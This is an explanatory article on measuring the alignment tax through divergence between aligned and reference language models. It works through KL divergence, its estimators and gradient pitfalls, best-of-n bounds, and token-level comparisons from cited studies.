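# Similarity to the base model as a measure of alignment cost

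## Base models, aligned models and the cost of alignment

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict how a very large body of writing continues, then train it again to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and write in a manner people like. Researchers call this further training alignment. It can make the model worse at things it could do before, such as arithmetic or programming, a loss known as the alignment tax or alignment cost. Measuring this loss directly takes a long series of tests. It is easier to measure the distance between the changed model's probabilities and those of the model it came from, and researchers often treat a small distance as a sign that an intervention has done little damage to the model's abilities. How far that is justified depends on what the distance measures and which model is used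 for comparison.

### From the next token to a whole response

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and those probabilities add up to 1. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that precedes it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write as

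$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the model, x the prompt, y the response and y_t its t-th token. Small shifts compound along the way. If a model gives probability 0.7 to each token of a three-token response, the whole response has probability 0.343. Lower each step to 0.5 and the figure falls to 0.125.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model prompts with ready-made answers and raises the probability of each successive token in those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers fit a "reward model" to the comparisons, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT works token by token, while RLHF scores the complete response and also shows the model what to avoid. Activation steering leaves the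 model's learned parameters unchanged and adds a vector to its internal state while it runs. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes this as h + αv, where h is the state at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is its strength.

These operations are very different, but each changes the model's next-token probabilities for the same text, so one measure can work for all of them.

### Four measures of drift

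Drift is any measured difference between the outputs of the changed model and those of a reference model, a fixed model used as the baseline. For example, a reply to some prompt might have only three possible first tokens: "Sure", "Well" and "Sorry". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After alignment, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so a fifth of the total probability has moved from "Sure" to "Sorry".

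The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and it then averages these logarithms using the probabilities of one of the models as weights. Forward KL, written KL(reference ‖ changed model), uses the reference model's probabilities:

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.126$$

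The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. Reverse KL, written KL(changed model ‖ reference), turns the ratios over and uses the changed model's probabilities as weights:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.161$$

Reverse KL is larger here because the probability of "Sorry" has tripled, and reverse KL weights that token by 0.3, while forward KL weights it by only 0.1.

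The direction of the KL divergence matters much more when one of the models gives a token almost no probability. *MaD-RL* (2026) notes that forward KL becomes infinite if the changed model gives zero probability to something the reference could produce, and reverse KL becomes infinite in the opposite case. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a probability close to zero is enough to make the divergence very large. Forward KL is therefore the better measure for detecting outputs that have disappeared, and reverse KL for detecting new ones.

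Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, here (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.2 means that no set of tokens has gained or lost more than 20 percentage points of probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the two distributions, which gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and then takes the mean of the two models' KL divergences from that average. In the example this is about 0.035 nats. It is the same whichever model comes first, and it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693 nats. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives this bound as a reason for using it.

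These measures need not agree about which of two changes is the larger. Suppose a different intervention removes "Sorry" altogether and gives its share to "Sure":

| Measure | Reference against (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | Reference against (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.126 nats | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.161 nats | 0.107 nats |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.035 nats | 0.036 nats |

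Removing "Sorry" is half as large a change as the original one by total variation, infinitely larger by forward KL, and almost the same size by Jensen–Shannon divergence. A claim that one method "stays closer" than another is therefore incomplete without the measure and, for KL, the direction. The labels "forward" and "reverse" don't reliably identify the direction either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) at one point calls KL(aligned ‖ base) the forward divergence, but under the definitions above it is the reverse KL.

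The same four definitions apply to whole responses. Nobody can list every possible response, though, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples.

### What alignment costs, and how researchers measure it

Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. An early measurement came from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a very mild intervention, a long prompt placed before the user's question. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They ran models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without the prompt and compared the scores.

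On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models, apparently because it confused them, and raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size, although changes in the test's formatting moved them by much more. Askell and colleagues concluded that this kind of alignment does little harm to the performance of large models, and warned that stronger interventions might still do significant harm.

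They did not compare these scores with a measure of drift. Still, the large models' coding scores rose, so the prompt must have changed their output probabilities. On those tests, then, drift from the original model came with better coding scores.

Later work has mostly kept this measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score after it, so a negative tax is an improvement. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike calls this a performance tax, to distinguish it from the money and time that alignment takes. He suggests that a more practical unit is the extra computation the aligned model needs to match its score from before alignment. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%.

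Kim and colleagues give a recent example, measured in benchmark points. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on human judgements about harmless answers. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The model's average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and mathematics fell by 5.42 points, from 76.86 to 71.44. Its agreement with human preferences, the share of held-out pairs in which it gave the preferred response the higher probability, rose by 8.67 points.

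Training on a chosen 5% of the data instead reduced the capability loss to 0.93 points and increased the gain in agreement to 10.82. A random 5% did nearly as well on capability, with a loss of 1.08 points, but raised agreement by only 7.00. Most of the reduction in capability loss therefore seems to have come from training on less data, while careful selection mainly improved alignment. Training another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same full dataset lowered its capability by just 1.49 points, so the alignment tax is not a fixed loss of capability per unit of alignment.

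### Two claims that are easy to run together

The formulas above make drift measurable in principle, though sampling, long responses and the choice of prompts cause practical problems. Saying that less drift means less capability lost is a further claim. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, this claim is common, and the field typically judges alignment methods by the reward they reach at a given KL divergence, using the divergence as a proxy for how much of the base model's general capability survives. The same thinking lies behind the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes divergence from the reference model.

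*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that forward KL, measured on the task a model is learning, predicts how much the model forgets on unrelated tasks, whichever training method is used.

A model with zero drift from its base model on every prompt gives the same outputs, so it has lost nothing, but it is also no safer. Alignment is meant to change some outputs, and Lambert gives an example of how large the wanted change can be. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the purely pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with senators, executive orders and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and related training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. A measure of drift would show a big difference between the two, but few users would prefer the base model's response.

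Whether drift is a fault depends on the prompts where it occurs. Target prompts are those on which developers mean to change the model's behaviour, and ordinary prompts are those on which they mean it to stay the same. If the three-token example above belongs to a request for help with a poison, the developers intended the move from "Sure" to "Sorry". If it belongs to a request for help with a cake, the same move is a fault, because the model now starts to refuse a harmless question three times as often. All four measures give the same numbers in both cases. Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is striking partly because they measure drift on target prompts and find that it predicts losses on ordinary ones.

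Drift on ordinary prompts is not always harmful either. Suppose the three tokens are possible answers to a factual question. When the aligned model samples its answer, it is 20 percentage points less accurate than the base model if the first token is correct, and 20 points more accurate if the third is. If the software always takes the most likely token, accuracy does not change, because the first token still leads with 0.5. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, makes a related point about the model's internal representations. If safety and capability each correspond to directions in the representation space, a shift at right angles to the capability directions does not reduce capability, but a shift of the same size along them can reduce it a lot.

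In real models, alignment has improved some predictions and worsened others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of pretrained models and their aligned versions on predicting what people do in games. In games of several rounds, such as bargaining, the pretrained model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games the aligned models won by about four to one, and they also did better on choices between simple lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment pulls predictions towards how people ought to act, which helps where people do act that way and hurts once they start to bluff and retaliate. A single figure for drift cannot show that the same training had opposite effects on two closely related kinds of prediction.

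### Which model is the "base"?

In the strict sense, a base model has been trained only to predict text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, use the term this way and call anything with later training an "instruct" model. Much of the literature on alignment cost uses the term more loosely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their base model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Kim and colleagues describe their reference as "the initial pre-trained model prior to alignment", but they start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shenfeld and colleagues use Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct as the "base" language model in their experiments. "Reference model" is the safer term in all these cases.

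A study that starts from an instruct model measures only the alignment cost of the latest step. The 5.42-point loss that Kim and colleagues found came from additional harmlessness training on a model that Meta had already aligned. The starting score includes any losses or gains from Meta's own training, and a method that stays close to the reference model preserves both.

Those earlier effects can be large, in either direction. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 29.0% to 67.2% on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems. Keeping that model close to its pretrained version would have lost most of this usable skill. On the easier school arithmetic of GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 95.4% without the tuning and 91.5% with it.

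Starting from a purely pretrained model raises a different problem, because its wrong answers may not be attempts at right ones. Chan and colleagues point out that textbooks contain mistaken solutions followed by explanations of the mistake, and that a pretrained model may continue a question the same way, since it is trained to produce likely text rather than correct text. A rise in scores after alignment can then mean that the model has learned to answer questions, with no change in its knowledge. Much of the drift would likewise be a change of format. Shapira and colleagues checked for this by giving both models in each pair the same plain text, and then the same chat format. The pretrained models still came out ahead on the multi-round games by about five to one each time, so formatting did not explain the difference in that case.

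*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have learned from the outputs of other language models, and prefers OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text. A base model trained on many chatbot answers already partly resembles an aligned one, so its measured drift after alignment will be smaller.

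## Measuring KL divergence over whole responses

After choosing a reference model, researchers usually want its divergence from the changed model over complete responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, far too many to sum over. Researchers can instead estimate the divergence from a sample of responses, because it splits into per-token divergences that software can compute exactly and then average over the sample.

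### How the divergence splits into tokens

Take reverse KL, and write π for the changed model and π_ref for the reference. Since log probabilities add up along a response, so do the log ratios between the two models:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Now fix a position t and the tokens before it, known as the prefix. Averaged over the tokens the changed model might write next, the t-th term is simply the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. It remains to average over the prefixes, and these have to come from the changed model, because its responses are the ones being averaged:

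$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. For forward KL the two models change places everywhere, including in the choice of prefixes.

Adding a second token to the earlier example shows how much the prefixes matter. After "Sorry", the response continues with either "I", the start of a refusal, or "for", the start of an apology for the delay. The changed model assigns "I" a probability of 0.9, and the reference model assigns it 0.3. The reverse KL of the second token is therefore 0.794 nats after "Sorry" and zero after "Sure" and "Well", where the two models continue identically. The changed model produces "Sorry" 30% of the time, so the reverse KL of the two-token response is 0.161 + 0.3 × 0.794, or 0.400 nats. Sampling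 the first token from the reference model, which produces "Sorry" only 10% of the time, would give 0.241 nats. This figure mixes the two directions of KL and differs from the forward KL, which is 0.229 nats.

Mixtures like this can be useful if they are deliberate. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, wanted a penalty on steering vectors that they had to compute only once, so they took prefixes from the unsteered model. They proved that when the steering is weak, the resulting gradient matches that of the true reverse KL to first order in the steering strength. Their bound on the error from the prefixes grows with the total steering applied at earlier positions, and they offer no guarantee for strong interventions. This is expected, because the reference model's own text is less informative about a steered response the more that response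 differs from anything the reference model would write.

### Length

No term in the chain rule is negative, so longer responses accumulate more divergence. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response comes to 10 nats, which means that a typical response from the changed model is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the reference. For a typical single token, the ratio is about 1.05. A per-token figure from one paper therefore cannot be compared directly with a per-response figure from another.

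Response length can also reverse a ranking. A model with 0.04 nats per token that writes 400-token answers is 16 nats from its reference, while one with 0.05 nats per token and 200-token answers is only 10 nats away. The per-token figure can also be calculated in two ways. If a 10-token response and a 100-token response each total 1 nat, the average of their per-token rates is 0.055, but their total divergence divided by their total number of tokens is 0.018.

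Whether the KL penalty is a sum or a mean affects what the model learns in training. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a summed penalty with a fixed coefficient grows with the length of the response, which can favour short answers for no good reason. Dividing by length removes this bias.

KL divergence also gives weaker guarantees for longer responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses it to limit how much two models can differ in the average similarity between two responses from the same model. If the divergence per token is constant, this limit grows with the square root of the response length, and it no longer rules out any difference once the total reaches one nat. At 0.05 nats per token, that happens after 20 tokens. The models may still behave similarly at greater lengths, but the KL divergence no longer guarantees it.

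### Estimating the divergence from samples

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, gives short code for the usual procedure. The code generates a response with the changed model, computes the response's log probability under both models, and subtracts the reference model's value from the changed model's. The average difference over many responses estimates the reverse KL. If r is the reference model's probability for the sampled response divided by the changed model's, each sample contributes −log r.

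Individual contributions can be negative, although KL divergence never is. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described two alternatives that avoid this, half the square of log r and the expression r − 1 − log r. On the original three-token example, they give:

| Estimator | "Sure" (r = 1.4) | "Well" (r = 1) | "Sorry" (r = 1/3) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
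| −log r | −0.336 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.161 | 0.63 |
| ½(log r)² | 0.057 | 0 | 0.603 | 0.209 | 0.26 |
| r − 1 − log r | 0.064 | 0 | 0.432 | 0.161 | 0.18 |

The changed model outputs "Sure" half the time, so the plain log ratio is negative for half of all samples. Half the squared log ratio is never negative but averages 0.209, about 30% too high. The third estimator is never negative and averages 0.161, the true value. It adds r − 1 to the plain log ratio, which cancels much of the noise without changing the average, because r averages 1 over the changed model's samples (0.5 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓).

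Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the means were a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the true KL was 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of the plain log ratio was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for each of the other two estimators. Reducing the error to 10% of the true value would take about 40,000 samples with the plain log ratio and about 200 with r − 1 − log r. When the means were one standard deviation apart, the other two estimators had little advantage over the plain log ratio, and half the squared log ratio was off by 25% on average. Schulman concluded that r − 1 − log r appeared to be strictly better than half the squared log ratio.

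That recommendation fails badly on whole responses from language models. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model, to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the version before that training. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain log ratio gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while r − 1 − log r, applied to complete responses, gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

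The cause is the rare response, here a negative review, that the old model would have written readily but the new one almost never writes. For such a response, r is enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing r. Even without that instability, the estimate is likely to be unreliable. At 6.76 nats a typical r is around 0.001, so the r − 1 term lowers most samples by nearly one nat, and only a few huge values can make up the difference. The same expression is much more reliable when computed for each token, where r is usually near 1.

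Amini and colleagues' estimator uses the chain rule. The changed model writes a response, and the software computes the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, then adds these up. The only remaining randomness is in the sampled prefixes, so the estimate for a single-token response is exact, at 0.161 nats whichever token the model picks. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellization. Amini and colleagues proved that the estimator is unbiased and never noisier than the plain log ratio, and it cannot be negative. On the film reviews it gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11, which cuts the number of samples needed by about half. The extra calculation takes little compute, since the model already computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary to write each token.

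Memory is the harder constraint during training, where the software must store all those probabilities. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compute the exact divergence on the k most probable tokens and estimate the rest from one more sampled token. Leaving out the rest is simpler but biases the result, sometimes severely. In the three-token example, summing over only the reference model's two most probable tokens, "Sure" and "Well", gives a reverse KL of −0.168 nats.

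### A correct value can have the wrong gradient

Only an estimator's value matters when measuring a finished model. Many training methods also use the estimate as a penalty, and then its gradient matters too, because it determines how the penalty changes the model's parameters, in both direction and strength. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that an estimator can give the correct value but the wrong gradient.

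Changing a model's parameters changes both the log ratios and which responses the model produces. Ordinary automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so it picks up only the first effect, which averages zero for the plain log ratio. For example, if a small amount of probability ε moves from "Sure", which has probability 0.5, to "Sorry", which has probability 0.3, log π falls by ε/0.5 for "Sure" and rises by ε/0.3 for "Sorry". These changes cancel when weighted by the two probabilities. But the true reverse KL rises by 1.435ε, and a correct penalty would oppose the move with that strength. Differentiating half the square of the log ratio gives the correct 1.435, although its value is wrong as an estimate of the KL. Differentiating r − 1 − log r gives 1.067, which is the gradient of the forward KL.

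The estimate can instead go in the reward. The software then subtracts it from the response's score as a plain number, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes low-scoring responses less likely. This captures the second effect but not the first. For the log ratio, the omission does no harm because the first effect is zero.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared these choices in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with several penalty strengths. The table shows their results next to the size of the push in the three-token example, where the correct figure is 1.435.

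| Estimator and where it goes | Push in the example | Training runs of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| −log r, in the reward | 1.435 | stable |
| −log r, in the loss | 0 | unstable at several penalty strengths |
| r − 1 − log r, in the reward | 0.368 | partial or complete collapse |
| r − 1 − log r, in the loss | 1.067 | stable |

The popular training method GRPO uses the setting in the last row. This setting is stable because it pulls the model towards the reference, but it did less well than putting the log ratio in the reward. With the weakest penalty tested, Qwen scored 50.8% on college physics with the correct gradient and 42.9% with the GRPO setting, although neither run had trained on physics. The gap was smaller on the mathematics problems, at 64.0% against 61.3%. For Llama, the larger gains were in mathematics.

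Adding an estimate to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient (0.368 + 1.067 = 1.435). When Shah and colleagues did this with r − 1 − log r, Qwen's physics score rose from about 37% to 45%, which is the best evidence that the gradient itself is responsible. Some apparent effects of KL penalties may therefore come from how the penalties were programmed. But a correct penalty doesn't always help. Doubling its strength lowered Qwen's physics score from 50.8% to 41.9%, so in this case holding the model closer to its reference did not protect its score on an unrelated subject.

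Researchers disagree about whether the right target is the gradient of the full response-level divergence, which penalizes each token for its own divergence and all the divergence that comes after it. Tang and Munos regard a penalty that omits the later tokens as incomplete. Zhang and Ba omit them on purpose, and found that the response-level version does not help for long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards. Their models improved, but they had also replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the model in training, so their headline scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty. With a moving reference, KL is also a poor measure of distance from the original model, even when it is small.

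Other experiments fit the theory better. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that do not write strictly from left to right, and reports that only the estimator using half the squared log-ratio gave stable and effective learning. Amini and colleagues also derived a version of their estimator for gradients. Over five runs, it gave much steadier rewards and divergences than plain sampling.

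The difficulty comes from sampling the model being trained. Amos (2026) notes in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that when the samples come from the fixed reference model, the log ratio and its corrected version both give the right gradient for forward KL.

### Best-of-n sampling, a case with a formula

Theory gives the KL divergence for best-of-n sampling, a common intervention, with almost no extra work. The reference model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of responses the user sees without changing the model's parameters.

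To calculate the divergence, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. Ordinary responses are spread evenly over these ranks. The best of n has density nu^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and over the selected responses log u averages −1/n. The reverse KL is therefore

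$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats, regardless of response length. Over a 200-token response, that averages less than 0.01 nats per token, whereas a fine-tuned model that averages 0.05 nats per token drifts by 10 nats over the same length.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers used as an exact result, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

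The derivation above assumes in effect that no two of the n responses are the same. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if every response has a probability under about 1 in 48,000. Long free-form answers will normally meet that condition. Multiple-choice answers will not, so for these they propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability for the selected response. In the two-output example, it follows the true value closely. They conjecture, without proof, that on average the estimator never falls below the true divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

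The formula overstates how far best-of-n drifts, which puts the method at a disadvantage when researchers compare methods by reward at a given KL. The direction of the KL matters even more. Under the same assumption of distinct responses, the forward KL is n − 1 − log n, which at n = 16 is 12.2 nats. Reverse KL is small because selection seldom produces responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but forward KL is large because selection nearly eliminates the low-scoring half of what that model would have written.

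### What can distort the figure

Most text-generation software can set the probability of improbable tokens to zero. If an evaluator does this to the reference model before scoring, any response token outside the remaining set makes the reverse KL infinite. Longer responses are more likely to contain such a token. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 at each position, 18% of 200-token responses will contain at least one.

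Truncating the changed model's distribution can cause an error that is harder to notice. The correction in r − 1 − log r requires the changed model to give some probability to everything the reference model might produce, as Amini and colleagues mention in a footnote. In the earlier variant that removes "Sorry", the true reverse KL is 0.107 nats, but this estimator averages 0.007. Computing from the full distributions avoids both problems, although the result then describes a model that isn't quite the one people run. Cutting responses off at a maximum length is less troublesome. It drops terms from the end of the chain-rule sum, all of them zero or positive, so the measured figure can be too low but not too high.

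Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before sampling, can greatly change the measured drift. In the three-token example, the reverse KL is 0.161 nats at the standard temperature of 1, 0.045 at 2, and 0.429 at 0.5. At zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, both models answer "Sure" and the divergence is zero. Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another causes a bigger problem, because the samples no longer come from the distribution in the formula. According to the page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the result on tokens from any other source is still a non-negative divergence, but it estimates neither direction of KL.

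Two models can be compared token by token with the chain rule only if they divide text into the same tokens and end responses by the same rule. A model and its fine-tuned version usually meet these conditions, but models from different developers usually do not. The calculation also requires token probabilities, so it cannot be done with a commercial service that returns only text. A service that returns only the top few probabilities leaves the evaluator with a partial sum, like the one that came out negative above.

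When two models are nearly identical, rounding can make their log probabilities equal or introduce errors larger than the real difference. In an example Amos gives, a true log ratio of 10⁻⁸ comes out as zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Errors that small hardly matter in a report of drift, but they are larger in the 16-bit formats common in training. A very small measured divergence after a mild intervention is therefore worth checking by comparing the reference model with itself, using the same software.

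Finally, every figure is an average over some set of prompts. If the divergence is 50 nats on one prompt and zero on the other 99, the average is 0.5 nats, the same as if it were 0.5 nats on all 100. The choice of prompts also affects how reliable the estimate is. In the film-review experiment, the unstable estimator performed worst on neutral openings and on negative ones that worked against the model's training.

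## Which tokens in a response change

The same total divergence can come from slight changes at every token of a response or from large changes at a few. The per-token terms of the chain rule distinguish these cases. Researchers who compared models token by token found that a fine-tuned model and the model it came from agree closely at most positions. The few positions where they disagree can still determine whether an answer is correct.

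### Ranking the aligned model's tokens

An early comparison of this kind used ranks instead of divergences. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had aligned models answer 1,000 prompts, always taking the most probable token. At each position they gave the base model, here a purely pretrained one, the same prompt and answer so far, and recorded its rank for the aligned model's token. They called a token "unshifted" if the base model also ranked it first, "marginal" if it ranked it second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked it lower.

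Lin and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7b-chat, which had gone through both SFT and RLHF, with Llama-2-7b. In the conference version of the paper, they report that 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. The tuned models in the other two pairs, Vicuna-7b (built on Llama 2) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (built on Mistral-7B), had gone through only SFT. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share across all three pairs at 5% to 7%, slightly below their 7.8% for Llama-2-7b-chat.

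Most of the shifted tokens expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "apolog" (the start of "apologize"). In an answer about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" and most of the words about the dog's size were unshifted. The base model could write the rest of that answer when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The base and aligned models differed most at the start of a response. The average KL divergence between them fell as the response went on, and after about five tokens, the aligned model's choice had an average rank better than fifth in the base model's predictions.

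Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment is largely superficial, teaching a model how to speak while its knowledge comes from pretraining. To test this, they gave base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral-7B with this prompt averaged 4.63, ahead of Mistral-7B-Instruct at 4.44. Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33, a little behind its chat version at 4.47. These results are good evidence for their conclusion in ordinary conversation, though Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need tuning.

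Shallow changes can still introduce factual errors. Mistral-7B with the prompt answered correctly that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that Facebook had not changed its name. The instruct model's answer began with "No", so it was wrong from the first word.

Ranks are easy to read, but they discard the probabilities. If the base model is split 51% to 49% between two tokens and the aligned model is split 49% to 51%, the aligned model's top token is marginal, although the reverse KL is only 0.0008 nats. The top token is also marginal if the base model gives the two tokens 99% and 1% and the aligned model gives them 10% and 90%, but the reverse KL is then 3.8 nats. In the earlier three-token example, "Sure" counts as unshifted even though a fifth of the probability has moved to "Sorry". Even two unrelated models would have an unshifted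 share above zero, because many tokens are almost determined by what precedes them, like the second half of a long word, and the models would agree on a good number of those.

### Divergence at each position

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team and partner universities, kept the probabilities in *Sparse but Critical*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a problem and training favours correct responses. This trains for capability rather than alignment, which is useful here because each changed token's effect on capability is easy to measure.

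Meng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B, a base model in the strict sense, as their main reference model. They compared it with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. SimpleRL used a fairly restrictive training recipe, while DAPO used a looser one, with no KL penalty and more room for a token's probability to rise at each update. Each version generated 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained model and the base model at every position in those responses. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

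These percentages depend partly on how the tokens were sampled. Meng and colleagues used "top-p" sampling at 0.7, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 70%, and they cut both distributions this way before comparing them. If one model gives a token 75% and the other gives it 99%, both keep only that token and the divergence is zero. The cut can also increase the divergence. In the three-token example, it leaves the reference model with only "Sure" and the changed model with "Sure" and "Sorry", which raises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.035 to 0.15 nats. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and still found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions, so the changes are sparse even without the cut, though the exact percentages vary.

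On average, the changes were largest at the beginning of a response, where the model chooses its approach, and rose again slightly at the end, where it formats the answer and stops. In individual responses, however, large divergences were scattered throughout. A token's identity poorly predicted whether it had changed. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the great majority of its occurrences showed almost no divergence.

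Meng and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train the same base model on 42,000 solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model differed from the base model at many more positions than the one trained with reinforcement learning, and these were spread along the whole response. It also more often promoted tokens to which the base model had given a low probability. One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning used another model's text, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own.

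In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast using the older rank method. They trained models on reasoning problems derived from computer programs, with either SFT or GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that SimpleRL also uses.

| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat against Llama-2-7b (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
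| SFT against its starting model (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO against its starting model (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After SFT, the shifted words included many from the phrasing of the training problems, such as "requested" and "allowed". After GRPO, they were more often words for steps in a calculation, such as "count" and "sum".

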